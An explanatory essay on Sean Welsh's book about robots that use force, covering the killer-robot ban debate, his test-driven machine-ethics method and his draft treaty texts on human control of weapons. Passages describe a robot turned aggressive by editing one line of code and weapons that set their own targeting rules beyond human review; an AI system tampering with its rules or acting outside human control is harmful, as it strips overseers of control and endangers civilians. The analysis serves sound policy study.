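# Sean Welsh's "Ethics and Security Automata" and the doctoral work behind it

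## The debate over armed robots and the making of the book, up to 2017

*Ethics and Security Automata* (2017) is a book by Sean Welsh, a philosopher and computer programmer, about robots that use force on people. Welsh calls these machines "security automata", a term that covers military and police robots and civilian robots with everyday security duties, such as minding a child. He wrote the book as a doctoral student at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand, while AI researchers and diplomats were arguing over whether to ban weapons that pick their own targets.

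Welsh came to the subject from commercial software. After a philosophy degree at the University of New South Wales, he taught English, ran a backpackers' hostel and advised an Australian politician, then fell into web development in 1995. He said in Quillette's *Robot Ethics and Colonial Legacies with Sean Welsh* (2025) that he has earned his living as a self-taught programmer ever since. His employers included British Telecommunications, Telstra and the credit-rating firm Fitch Ratings. In the same interview, he explained his doctorate in simple terms as being about Asimov's laws, the rules for robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. He wanted to know how to get a robot to make a moral decision.

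That project is called machine ethics. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, define it as enabling autonomous systems to uphold the ethical, legal and social norms of their surroundings. In a podcast interview, *The Good Robot* (2020), Welsh told the roboticist Christoph Bartneck that a robot does wrong if it brings coffee when you ask for tea, and so does a guard robot that lets attackers in. In *Luís Moniz Pereira & Ari Saptawijaya, Programming Machine Ethics* (2016), a textbook review, Welsh separated this programming work from the wider argument over "killer robots", but he addressed both in his own book.

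The killer robots in this debate are autonomous weapons systems, which select and engage targets without human intervention. An armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a preset description would qualify, but a drone whose remote pilot chooses each target would not. States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, and much of the discussion concerns two duties in international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict.

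The duty of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. A machine guarding a road would have to tell an insurgent with a rifle from a farmer who carries one for protection against wild dogs. The duty of proportionality requires attackers to hold fire, even on a lawful target, if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect to gain. They may destroy an ammunition truck on an empty road, but probably not the same truck outside a full school. The law gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so the rule is hard to write as code.

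### The open letter of July 2015

The AI professors Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. States had met under the CCW that April, and Walsh told *Communications of the ACM* (2015) that he hoped the letter would help the UN talks. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 others among the first signatories. A later copy from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis.

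The signatories' main argument was that autonomous weapons would spread. They wrote that the weapons were feasible within years, and that an arms race was close to inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons would need no rare materials, so every significant power could mass-produce them. They would then reach terrorists and dictators through the black market, and would be ideal for assassinations or for killing a particular ethnic group. The signatories also feared a public backlash against AI as a whole. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

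This argument does not depend on the robots fighting badly. Even if a weapon obeyed the law perfectly when a careful army used it, it would still be cheap, and a warlord could buy one and change its instructions.

Two days later, Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had supported the campaign early on but changed his mind, published a rebuttal, *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015). He argued that no robot really kills without human intervention, because programmers build it and a commander decides to use it. He pointed out that the Australian Navy already had guns that could detect, assess and destroy incoming missiles on their own, and that nobody objected to them, since they operate far out at sea where the risk to civilians is close to nil. He suspected that the signatories really feared sentient robots, which he thought would never exist. He considered UN bans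 virtually useless because "bad guys" ignore them, and wanted practical regulation of what he regarded as highly automated machinery.

Walsh answered point by point in The Conversation. He wrote that a Samsung sentry robot in the Korean demilitarized zone had an automatic mode in which it could identify and kill people up to four kilometres away with no human involved. He considered the naval guns irrelevant because they were defensive, and the signatories did not object to defensive weapons. He also pointed out that the letter did not mention sentience. On bans, he wrote that no army was using blinding lasers, which the UN had banned in 1998, and that stigma had limited the use even of land mines and cluster munitions. His main complaint was that Galliott never described where an arms race would end.

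Walsh has the better argument on sentience and on the record of bans. The two men mean different things by human intervention. Galliott counts everyone who designed or deployed the machine. By that standard no weapon could ever be autonomous, and the word would no longer distinguish a sentry gun from a rifle. But the machine Walsh uses to show that robots can kill people unaided is a fixed border sentry, which is about as defensive as a weapon gets. If the ban covers only offensive weapons, it may well not cover the sentry, which is a problem for Walsh's side.

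### Why Welsh did not sign

Welsh's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* appeared on 3 August 2015. He noted the same restriction to offensive weapons and attributed it to the billions that NATO members, Israel, Japan, South Korea and others had spent on defensive systems such as Patriot and Phalanx, which they would never agree to ban. He also rejected the worry that weapons work would tarnish the field. Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park served military ends, he argued, so if such work tarnishes AI, "AI was born tarnished". In his view, the AI arms race began in the 1940s and never stopped.

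He then listed six worries about autonomous weapons that he said the letter had left out:

- Robots cannot tell friend, foe and civilian apart.
- Robots cannot calculate proportionality, for instance whether killing an important terrorist is worth risking the deaths of children.
- Nobody can hold a robot responsible, since it has no free will, and this opens an "accountability gap".
- Robots make war cheaper to enter and so more likely.
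- Robots speed up the decline of martial valour that remotely piloted aircraft began.
- Robots should not make the decision to kill people.

The list is not quite fair to the letter, which does mention that replacing soldiers with machines lowers the threshold for going to battle, but doesn't base its case on that point.

Welsh took all six seriously but drew the opposite conclusion from the signatories. He declined to sign because, he argued, AI and robotics researchers had the skills to work on these problems, and the work might produce weapons that reduce casualties. He wanted researchers to read the Australian Defence Force's manual on the law of armed conflict, identify which duties of service personnel a machine could take over, and work out how to represent those duties in a form that a computer can process. Governments could then set policy on "hard data derived from experiments".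 He preferred the Australian manual to the American ones, saying that the United States had not signed the main treaties. That claim is too strong, because the United States signed the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions without ratifying them, and it is a party to the CCW.

In March 2015 Scoop's *Roboticist Says Robots Could Save Lives, To Talk On Campus* (2015) announced a public lecture at Canterbury by Ron Arkin, a roboticist who thinks that robots in war could save soldiers' lives and ultimately reduce civilian casualties. Welsh explained the reasoning simply in Newstalk ZB's *Killer robots discussed at university*. A robot doesn't care about being shot, so it can wait until someone shoots at it before it fires back, which human soldiers are not prepared to do. In an interview with the Red Cross, ICRC's *Australia QA Professor Chris Jenks*, Professor Chris Jenks said that even disciplined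 soldiers are relatively inaccurate when they use force under stress. If so, a robot could improve on human soldiers without being perfect.

Experiments could settle only some of the six worries. A trial could measure how often a machine mistakes a farmer for a fighter. It could also score proportionality, but only if people first agreed on the right answers, which would be difficult. Whether cheap robots make wars more likely is a factual question, but no laboratory experiment could answer it. Data also seem unlikely to persuade someone who holds that a machine should never decide to kill, since that person would object even to a flawless machine. Experiments on a weapon's conduct don't address the arms-race argument either. Welsh replied to that argument that the race had been going for seventy years, but this doesn't answer the prediction that its next products will be as cheap and common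 as Kalashnikovs.

Welsh showed a programmer's temperament in the article when he wrote that if researchers prove that a machine cannot process these norms, they should design a better machine that can. By that standard, researchers could never finally conclude that machines are unable to process the norms. But he also asked for a comparison of humans and robots on the battlefield, which could favor the humans.

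### The questions and plan of the book

Two years later, Welsh had turned the article's programme into a book about four questions. Can security automata make correct moral decisions to apply force to humans? If so, should people use them for that? Will they increase or decrease the total risk to humans? What regulation is appropriate?

Welsh usefully keeps these questions apart, since a machine might decide correctly and still be one that nobody should deploy. Asking about total risk can also reveal harm that a test of individual decisions would miss. In an invented example, robots halve the civilian deaths in each engagement but are so cheap to send that there are three times as many engagements. Total civilian deaths rise by half, even though every decision has improved. According to the publisher's summary, Welsh sets out to define the conditions under which robotic force both can and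 ought to be used to make people safer, so his answer to the "ought" question is a conditional yes.

Decisions to kill are only part of the subject. A childminding robot that grabs a toddler at the kerb uses force on a human being, and it needs some basis for judging that this is right but that pinning the child to the floor for refusing lunch would be wrong. Starting with such cases fits the approach Welsh explained to Bartneck in 2020. Most everyday morality is not remotely controversial, he said, and robots have to learn the "morally obvious" before anything contentious. He also saw a commercial reason to start there, since customers will buy a robot that does what nobody disputes. The book proposes that machines show measurable moral competence by passing "reasonable person" tests, which require them to decide as a reasonable person would. Welsh hopes this will capture the spirit of the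 law as well as its letter.

The chapters of *Ethics and Security Automata* follow the order of a software project. The book begins with an introduction and chapters on concepts and method. The next two chapters are named after project stages: "Requirements", when a team writes down what the program must do, and "Solution Design", when it decides how the program will do it. Four "Development" chapters cover tests of specific norms, knowledge representation (putting facts into a form a program can use), cases about basic physical needs, and cases about fairness and autonomy. The last chapters are "Moral Variation", "Testing" and "Production", the programmer's word for releasing software into real use.

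A software project depends on somebody being able to state the right outputs before the program exists. In payroll, Welsh's day job as of 2025, a legal document fixes what each worker is owed, even when the overtime clauses are complicated. Ethics has no such document, and Welsh admitted to Bartneck that the real challenge is getting humans to agree on what is ethical. He thinks people exaggerate the disagreement, though, since the law already settles perhaps a quarter or a third of ethics and the standard of the reasonable person fills the gaps between statutes. He would treat what still varies from place to place as localization, so a robot in a rabbi's house would leave pork off the menu, just as a buyer in Saudi Arabia installs a database with an Arabic interface.

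That works well for questions about pork but less well for the use of force, because people who disagree about what a robot may do can be in opposing armies on the same battlefield, each with its own settings.

The plan also assumes that the machine knows its situation. Bartneck pressed this point, since a real robot often doesn't know who is in front of it. Welsh replied that he works with "closed world assumptions", meaning that the program receives a complete description of the case and reasons only from that. For a weapon, much of the difficulty of distinction lies in getting that description right. In 2020, more than two years after publishing his book, whose last chapter is called "Production", Welsh said that the field still had to finish its requirements specification, that reproducing the reasonable person in AI would be extraordinarily difficult, and that the whole problem might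 take 40 or 50 years.

### Book first, thesis second

Routledge published the hardback on 9 November 2017, in the series "Emerging technologies, ethics and international affairs", according to the library record for *Ethics and security automata*. The copyright date is 2018, so some references give that year. The thesis, *Exploratory moral code* (2019), came later, and Routledge issued the paperback of *Ethics and Security Automata* (2021) on 30 June 2021. In 2025 Welsh recalled working on a PhD during New Zealand's COVID lockdown, but he must have misremembered, because Bartneck had introduced him as a Doctor of Philosophy on 17 March 2020, before the lockdown began.

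Welsh therefore based the book on unfinished doctoral work. He had already published part of it in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2016), where he translated four standard dilemmas from moral philosophy, including the trolley problem, into logic that a program can run.

The book and the thesis clearly share an approach. Welsh's abstract for *Exploratory moral code* describes defining a set of test cases and then writing code that passes them. The code ranks human interests, including basic physical needs, fairness and autonomy, and the book's development chapters group their cases under these same headings.

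The abstract and the publisher's summary of the book differ in their aims. In the abstract, Welsh gives machine ethics two purposes, to build moral competence into robots and to understand ethics better, and he writes mostly about the second. He reports tentative support for a moral theory that combines consequentialist, Kantian and contractualist ideas, and he wants ethics to be as much like science as possible. He does not mention weapons, risk or regulation. The publisher's summary leaves out the moral theory, and its intended readers include people in politics, law and military affairs who have to decide what robots may do.

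## How a robot is to decide: the method and test cases, 2017 to 2019

The thesis describes the method behind the book's plan. In its abstract, Welsh says he combines psychometric AI with test-driven development. Psychometric AI means judging a program by its test scores, much as psychologists judge people. In test-driven development, programmers write the tests before the code. Each of Welsh's tests is a moral problem with a right answer, which the program has to reach from the facts.

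The procedure has six steps:

1. The programmer fixes a set of test cases and the right answer to each.
2. The programmer describes each case as a set of directed graphs, which are points joined by arrows that never loop back. The arrows record classification (this man is a visitor), causation (this act leads to that death) and evaluation (that death is bad).
3. The graphs become statements of logic and mathematics that a computer can process.
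4. Facts in the case trigger "reactive duties". A person in danger, for instance, triggers a duty to save life.
5. If duties clash, the program calculates which action "is better than" the other, a relation that Welsh writes as ≻.
6. The better action is the robot's duty all things considered.

Many cases never reach the fifth step. Welsh gave Bartneck the example of a sick man who cannot get to the toilet, and a robot that should empty his bedpan. The program needs the information that emptying it leads to a good state and leaving it leads to a bad one. No other duty conflicts with this, so the robot empties the bedpan.

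### Logic without modal operators

Deontic logic is logic for reasoning about what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. The standard version, SDL, is a modal logic that puts an operator in front of a whole sentence, so O(p) means "it ought to be the case that p". SDL has trouble with rules like "don't do it, but if you do, do it gently", which matter to anyone who uses force. Let s mean that a guard robot strikes a visitor, and g that it strikes the visitor gently.

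- O(¬s): the robot ought not to strike the visitor.
- s → O(g): if it strikes, it ought to strike gently.
- s: it strikes.

The last two lines give O(g). Striking gently entails striking, and in SDL whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory, so O(g) gives O(s). The robot ought to strike and ought not to strike, which is a contradiction in SDL. The philosopher James Forrester published this puzzle in 1984, using murder instead of striking.

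Welsh uses what he calls "deontic predicate logic", which has no such operator. Obligation becomes an ordinary relation between things, like "is taller than". A line of it might look like Forbidden(robot, strike, visitor), though this isn't Welsh's notation. The act is just a name inside the brackets, so the program draws no conclusion about striking from a statement about striking gently unless the programmer writes a rule for it. The puzzle therefore doesn't arise by itself. Predicates also suit the rest of the design, because each arrow in a graph translates easily into one. The drawback is that the programmer has to write out every inference he wants.

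Welsh also keeps the "is better than" ordering outside the logic. Other researchers have tried to settle conflicts within the logic. Wright, in *Rightful Machines*, proposed answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Welsh's arrangement is simpler, since the logic is used only to work out which duties apply. But almost all of the ethics is then in the ordering, where the logic can't be used to check it.

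### Four ways to save five people

Welsh's most detailed published examples are the four dilemmas in his 2016 paper for the American Philosophical Association newsletter. In each, an agent called Kim, who may be a human or a robot, can save five people by killing one, so the duty to save life conflicts with the duty not to kill.

| Case | What would save the five | Who would die | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
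| Cave | Dynamiting a caver who is stuck in the exit as the water rises | A member of the same expedition | Kill one |
| Switch | Diverting a runaway tram into another tunnel | A worker on the same tramway | Kill one |
| Hospital | Harvesting a man's organs for five patients | A visitor to a sick relative | Let five die |
| Footbridge | Pushing a man onto the rails to stop the tram | A passer-by on his morning walk | Let five die |

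Welsh used the majority view to decide which answers were right. He acknowledged that the minority could be large, citing a poll in which 29 percent said they would push the man off the footbridge. A "reasonable person" test based on these answers therefore gives a failing grade to people whom most of us would still call reasonable.

Counting lives saved and lost gives the right answer in only two of the cases. In Cave, Welsh scores each life saved as one good and each death as one bad. Blowing up the trapped man gives five goods and one bad, a net score of +4, while doing nothing gives −4. By the same calculation, Kim should kill one person in the hospital to save five.

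One way out is the doctrine of double effect, which forbids killing as a means to an end but may permit it as a side effect. Luís Moniz Pereira and his co-authors had already written logic programs for it, as the survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) records. Welsh found the distinction arbitrary, since a surgeon could describe the donor's death as a side effect of relocating some organs. He also objected that the doctrine might let someone kill five people to save one and count their deaths as a side effect. The first objection is good, but the second overlooks the traditional doctrine's further requirement that the good be in proportion to the harm.

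Welsh looked instead at the person who would die. The cavers and the tram workers joined a shared project and accepted its risks, so the one who dies has, in his words, "bought a ticket in a lottery". The hospital visitor and the man on the footbridge did neither. Welsh calls them innocent and counts the death of an innocent as a hundred times worse, a figure he takes from the maxim that it is better to free a hundred guilty people than to convict one innocent. With that weight, the totals for Hospital come out as follows:

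- Harvest the organs: 5 − 100 = −95.
- Leave the visitor alone: 100 − 5 = +95.

So Kim leaves the visitor alone, and the method gives the right answer in all four cases. However, these cases don't show that the weight has to be 100. Welsh writes that it must be two orders of magnitude, "rather than one or three", but any weight above five passes the same four tests. The choice matters only in cases he did not test. At 100, for example, Kim would kill the visitor if his body could somehow save 101 patients.

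The weights are also inconsistent with Welsh's own definition of a non-innocent as someone who has assumed risk and shares in a project. The five patients have done neither, so they are as innocent as the visitor, yet Welsh gives them the ordinary weight of 1. If they got the weight his definition implies, harvesting would score 500 − 100 = +400, and the robot would kill the visitor. Welsh mentions that counting remote effects could fix this, because people would stop going to hospitals that harvested their visitors and more would die in the long run. He never puts a number on those effects.

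Welsh discusses one awkward variation, in which the man on the footbridge works for the tramway and is walking to his place on the line in a hard hat. He suggests that Kim could treat the man as partly innocent, or could hold that he stays innocent until he steps onto the line. On the second option, the weight of the man's life falls from 100 to 1 when he takes that step.

### The cases in the book

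A bookseller's list of terms for Welsh's book includes "speeding camera" and "bar robot" as well as the classic trolley problems. Judging by their names, the first two appear to be everyday cases about law enforcement and serving drinks, but the list doesn't include which duties clash or what Welsh decides. Autonomous weapons are on the list as a topic, but there is no battlefield scenario. The cases he worked through in the newsletter and with Bartneck are all civilian.

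The 2016 scheme might extend to war, though this extension is not Welsh's. Soldiers share a project and accept its risks, while civilians do not, so the line between innocent and non-innocent roughly matches the one required by the duty of distinction. With a weight of 100, a robot would accept the death of one civilian only to save more than a hundred soldiers. The law of armed conflict sets no such ratio and is probably more permissive. The fit is also imperfect because the enemy may lawfully shoot a conscript, who never freely accepted any risk.

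### Tiered utility

By the time of the thesis, Welsh had a more elaborate ordering, which he calls "tiered utility". It combines "moral force", a simple, approximate measure of how much good or harm an action does, with "lexical priority", which works like alphabetical order. The program compares two actions on the highest tier of human interests and goes down to the next tier only if they tie. Welsh lists six tiers: fairness, autonomy, basic physical needs, basic social needs, exploration and wants.

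The tiers rank physical needs above wants, so that no number of satisfied wants can add up to more than a life. Moral force lets the program distinguish one death from five, which it could not do with the tiers alone.

Welsh explained the difference between Switch and Hospital to Bartneck in 2020 by assumed risk, innocence and fairness. Everyone in Switch has accepted the danger, whereas the hospital visitor was minding his own business. In the language of the tiers, with scores that are illustrative and not Welsh's own, the contrast looks like this:

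| Action | Fairness | Autonomy | Basic physical needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: divert the tram | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Switch: do nothing | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Hospital: harvest the organs | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Hospital: do nothing | 0 | 0 | −5 |

In Switch the two actions tie on fairness and autonomy, so the robot compares the number of deaths and diverts the tram. In Hospital the actions already differ in the first column, so the robot compares no further. This avoids the problem with the 2016 weights, because the robot would spare the visitor even if a million patients needed him, and nobody has to decide whether the patients are innocent.

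The ordering comes from Welsh's moral theory, "triple theory ++". Derek Parfit's original triple theory, published in 2011, joined three traditions that philosophers usually treat as rivals. Welsh takes moral force from Henry Sidgwick's consequentialism. He takes two ideas from Immanuel Kant, the test of whether everyone could act on the same rule and the ban on treating people as a "mere means". He also takes two from T. M. Scanlon, the idea that a principle is wrong if people could reasonably reject it and a notion of proper motivation, which Welsh fleshes out with the work of psychologists such as Abraham Maslow. The "++" stands for three additions from John Rawls: lexical priority, a local "veil of ignorance" (choosing rules without knowing which person in the case you will be) and a floor constraint. The reactive duties go back to W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that we have several basic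 duties and that any of them can give way to a weightier one.

Kant's ban on using people as mere means also requires some version of a distinction Welsh rejected in 2016, when he refused to let the verdict depend on whether a death was a means or a side effect.

### Can a small unfairness outweigh many deaths?

Under strict lexical priority, even a slight wrong in a higher tier outweighs any harm in a lower one. For example, a robot might be able to save a thousand people from a flood only by letting one man jump the queue for sandbags. Jumping the queue is slightly unfair, and fairness is the top tier, so the robot keeps the queue in order and the thousand drown. Making the unfairness smaller doesn't change the decision, because moral force counts only within a tier.

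Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics have the same structure. In a clip from the Human-Robot Interaction Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021), Asimov explains that a robot must obey orders unless they violate the first law, which forbids harm to humans. Read literally, this rule would stop a robot from obeying an order that would save a city if someone's arm got bruised in the process.

Welsh's floor constraint might be meant to prevent this. He mentions it in the abstract without explaining it, but in Rawls's work a floor is a minimum guaranteed to everyone, whatever else society pursues. If staying alive is part of that minimum, the robot may depart from the queue's order and save the thousand.

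But the floor then causes a problem in the hospital case. The visitor falls below the minimum if the robot takes his organs, and the five patients fall below it if the robot does nothing. A robot programmed only to minimise the number of people below the floor will take the organs. To prevent that, the rule would have to forbid the robot from pushing people below the floor but not require it to lift others above it. That is the distinction between killing and letting die, which Welsh also declined to use in 2016. He could instead let the floor override only minor unfairness, but someone would then have to decide when unfairness becomes serious, which would reintroduce weights. A floor constraint can probably get the flood victims rescued, but only with an extra rule that settles much of the moral question.

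### What seventy passed tests show

Welsh told Bartneck that his robot works on about 70 test cases, and described it as "just a clone of my cognition". He chose the cases, supplied the answers and wrote the code. But if one procedure gives the right answer in 70 different cases without a special rule for each, its verdicts are at least consistent with one another. A programmer also has to state exactly what separates Switch from Hospital, which a philosopher can leave vague.

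The result doesn't show that the answers are right, because Welsh alone supplied them. It also doesn't show how the robot would handle a 71st case. For example, Welsh's four cases give the same answers whether the weight is 100, six or a million, so they can't show whether 100 would work in a new case. A better trial would use cases that other people wrote and kept hidden until the code was finished, with answers from a panel that included some of the 29 percent.

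Such a trial would still give the program a complete description of each case, a requirement that Welsh calls "all things represented". Under his closed-world assumption, whatever the description leaves out counts as false. This is harmless in a trolley problem, where the philosopher supplies all the facts. On a real road, a program with no record of a child in a truck's cab would conclude that no child was there.

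Welsh also assumed in the American Philosophical Association paper that every outcome was certain. He called this the most unrealistic feature of trolley problems and left probabilities to later research. Adding them would change the results a great deal. If the robot is 95 percent sure that the man with a rifle is an insurgent and not a farmer, the 2016 weights give his death an expected weight of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or 5.95, almost six times that of a known fighter's death. Strict tiers make the problem worse. If any chance of killing an innocent man counts as a loss of fairness, that chance rules out shooting regardless of anything in the lower tiers, so a robot that always has some doubt can't fire.

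Bartneck raised the case of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. He said the engineers had given the car some tolerance for uncertainty, because a car that braked at everything it failed to recognise would never get anywhere, and he asked who should set that threshold. Welsh called it a tuning problem and said the crash was a failure of sensing and classification, not of moral principle. But the threshold determines how much danger pedestrians must bear so that passengers can keep moving. That is a question of fairness, which Welsh places in his top tier. Later in the conversation, Welsh agreed that classifying an object as a human or a balloon can be a moral decision if the car is about to hit it.

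He generally answers such difficulties by starting with the morally obvious. Drawing on his time as a political adviser, he compared ethics to question time in the Australian parliament, which gets the most press coverage and makes politics look like a continuous fight. Yet by his count, four out of five government bills pass without argument. Starting with the obvious is sensible for a robot that stacks dishes or empties bedpans, but it helps less with weapons, because the obvious cases there, such as not shooting a child, are easy only after the machine has recognised the child.

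### One changed line

A robot that passes every test can still become dangerous if someone edits it. The roboticist Alan Winfield had built robots that choose by predicting consequences. Winfield (2025) recalled that his team wrote down a rule that turned out to match Asimov's first law, and realised that a machine could use an ordinary robot simulator to predict the results of its own actions and those of people.

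In 2016 Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield used this kind of design in a small experiment. A player had to choose between two buttons, and a robot helper had information about which one was correct. The robot did nothing if the player headed for the correct button, but waved its arms and pointed to it if the player headed for the wrong one. The researchers then made the robot competitive by changing a single line of code, and aggressive by changing the same line again. All three versions needed the same abilities, because a robot needs information about what is good for you to help you, and can use the same information against you.

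Welsh's code looks just as easy to alter. If someone changed the weight of an innocent life from 100 to 1, Hospital would become the same calculation as Cave, and the robot would harvest the organs with a score of +4. The test results on file would then be for a program the robot no longer runs.

A post on the robotics website Robohub describes two possible defences. Engineers could encrypt the ethical rules, or have the robot check them against a secure server and switch the rules off if the check fails. Neither would stop a determined hacker who stole the keys, and a failed check would leave the robot with no explicit ethics, which might be tolerable in a toy but not in an armed machine. The post concludes that engineering alone cannot guarantee the security of ethical robots and that regulators and legislators will have to help.

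## Where human control should sit: the two draft treaty texts of 2019

The last of the four questions in *Ethics and Security Automata* is "What regulation is appropriate?" To answer it, Welsh distinguishes two loops. In the policy loop, someone sets the rules a weapon will follow, such as which vehicles it may attack. In the firing loop, the weapon selects a target and engages it.

Welsh lists five points at which people can exercise "meaningful human control", the diplomats' phrase for the control humans must keep over weapons. Lawyers review a new weapon before an army fields it, under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. People also approve the targeting rules, switch the weapon on, take part in the firing loop, and switch the weapon off or order it back to base. If a machine devises its own rules, he still wants people to review them, so the rules must be in a form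 humans can inspect.

*We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*, an article in The Conversation, describes the same two loops using weapons already in service. The Patriot anti-missile system picks a target but waits for a person to press a button, so the human is "in" the firing loop. Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, fires unless a person presses abort, so the human is "on" the loop. Nobody can call off a mine, so the human is "off" the loop. But people decided in advance what would set off the mine, so a human is still in its policy loop.

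In a short conference paper, *Regulating Lethal and Harmful Autonomy*, Welsh (2019) turned these ideas into treaty language. The CCW already had five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, and he wrote key clauses for two versions of a sixth. Draft A requires a human in the firing loop, while Draft B requires one only in the policy loop. He called both drafts tentative and incomplete, though he noted that the protocol on blinding lasers is only 174 words long.

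### Three critical functions

Diplomats had spent years disagreeing about what "autonomous" means. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that part of the difficulty is that each definition addresses some concerns and omits others. Welsh defined autonomy by what job the machine does and whether a human takes part in it. He refused to define it by technology, because technology "changes every calendar quarter". A treaty that named neural networks, for example, would miss whatever replaced them.

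He divides targeting into three "critical functions":

- **Define:** settle which classes of object the weapon attacks, for example enemy radar stations.
- **Select:** sense an object, confirm that it fits the definition, and aim at it.
- **Engage:** fire at the object or use other force on it.

A weapon counts as an autonomous weapons system if it performs even one of these functions autonomously, that is, in the real world for a protracted period without external human control. Welsh accepts that the mines of the American Civil War were autonomous weapons by this standard. He also doesn't distinguish "automated" from "autonomous", so a government couldn't escape the treaty by calling its weapon highly automated machinery, a description Galliott had used in 2015.

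Welsh reserves "fully autonomous" for a weapon that defines, selects and engages targets with no human involvement. He knew of none in 2019. Other writers use the term more loosely. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) applies it to the Israeli Harpy, which can find and attack targets without supervision. Welsh would not, because people define the Harpy's targets as radars. Two governments could therefore agree to ban "fully autonomous weapons" but disagree about whether the ban covers the Harpy.

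### The shared articles

Both drafts cover weapons on land, at sea and in the air, including non-lethal ones, but do not regulate autonomous navigation or refuelling. As additions to the CCW, they would deal with weapons of war, so most of the book's other security automata, such as the childminding robot, would need different rules.

Both drafts require a "Responsible Officer", one or more people who take responsibility for the weapon's configuration, fitness for purpose and state of repair before a human activates it. The officer answers for what the weapon does until someone deactivates it. Welsh adapted the role from a "Responsibility Advisor" that Ron Arkin proposed in 2009. The drafts also require "auditable reasoning", which means the weapon's users must keep timestamped logs of the data behind its targeting decisions so an investigator can work out why it attacked.

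### Draft A and Draft B

Draft A is Welsh's interpretation of what groups such as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots want. Humans must define the targets, and a Responsible Officer must confirm each engagement "with a positive act". Draft B also requires humans to define the targets, but nobody has to approve each engagement. Instead, the officer must be satisfied that the weapon can obey the law of armed conflict when it attacks those targets.

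| Weapon | What it does itself | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | Selects and engages | Permits | Permits |
| Harpy | Selects and engages | Permits | Permits |
| Phalanx | Selects and engages | Permits | Permits |
| Taranis, a British stealth drone, if given onboard autonomy | Selects and engages | Bans | Permits |
| Future system that sets its own targeting rules | Defines, selects and engages | Bans | Bans |

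The first four weapons perform the same two functions, so Draft A can distinguish them only by its "grandfather clauses", which exempt weapons that armies already use widely. The exemptions cover anti-tank and anti-ship mines, some torpedoes, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. Incoming missiles arrive too fast for a human to approve each shot from Phalanx, so a special rule allows it to fire by itself if an officer can monitor it and abort.

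A grandfather clause normally protects what exists on a certain date, but Welsh's has no date, so it would also exempt a far more capable successor to the Harpy. Draft A also seems inconsistent about supervision. In his explanation, Welsh says it prohibits weapons that select and engage targets with no possibility of human intervention. By that description, an attack drone with an abort button would be allowed, but the article itself requires an officer to confirm each attack, so the drone would be prohibited.

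Draft B relies on a distinction from *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by the Dutch Advisory Council on International Affairs and the Dutch government's advisers on international law. The report distinguishes the "narrow loop" of selecting and engaging targets from the "wider loop" of the whole targeting process, in which people set the objectives, choose the targets and the weapon, consider the danger to civilians and decide to deploy. Welsh had also influenced the council, which cited his April 2015 article for the idea of a weapon "beyond the wider loop".

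Welsh thought Draft B had the better chance of adoption because the CCW works by consensus and the draft bans no existing weapons. Welsh (2018) had covered the history of earlier bans in *Army of None*, a review of a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. According to Scharre, a ban's success depends on how horrible the weapon seems, how useful it is and how many countries must cooperate. Blinding lasers were horrible and not very useful, so they were relatively easy to ban. Attempts between the world wars to ban submarines and bombers failed because those weapons were too useful.

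Draft B does well on these criteria because a weapon that chooses its own enemies is frightening, and Welsh could not see what interest any state would have in building one. Draft A would require more of states. A stealth aircraft that keeps radio silence can't wait for permission to fire, and Welsh expected that countries wanting top-tier air forces might insist on keeping the option of firing without it.

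Draft B has no exemptions, and its rule on logs applies to every autonomous weapon, including mines. An old contact mine keeps no records and destroys itself when it goes off. Draft B, read literally, would therefore outlaw it, although Welsh lists naval mines as permitted. He could fix this conflict with one more clause.

The more serious objection is that Draft B allows too much. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call the Dutch approach "overly permissive" because it places meaningful human control at the planning stage. They see a common weakness in attempts to apply one formula to every weapon and every use. The council had listed circumstances that weaken control: a long mission, a wide area, a broad description of the target, and many people or objects that might match it. It gave the example of a weapon that recognises vehicles by heat and shape and might attack a school bus. Draft B limits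 none of these circumstances directly. An officer could send a tank-hunting drone over an empty desert for ten minutes or over a province for a month, and the only safeguard would be the officer's judgement that the drone could comply with the law.

Nathan Wood, by contrast, argues that armies can permissibly use weapons that select and engage targets without human oversight at the time. This seems right for the desert, where the officer can foresee nearly everything the weapon might hit, but it is much less convincing for the province. A better draft would probably tie how much human control it requires to the time, place and target, as Draft A already does clumsily through its exemptions.

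### Who draws the edge of a target class?

Draft B depends on distinguishing rule-following systems from rule-initiating ones. A rule-following system applies targeting rules that people have defined or approved, while a rule-initiating system finds its own rules, perhaps in training data, and may even adopt goals that no human chose. Welsh considers it clearly unacceptable, and arguably already unlawful, for a system to set its own targeting policy and carry it out without human review.

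Many weapons would fall somewhere between the two. For example, officers might approve the target class "tanks", and engineers might then train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures. The network gives each object a score, and the weapon attacks anything above 0.9. If a yellow excavator on caterpillar tracks scores 0.93, the weapon attacks it. The officers chose the target class, but the excavator counted as a tank because of how the network had learned to classify objects.

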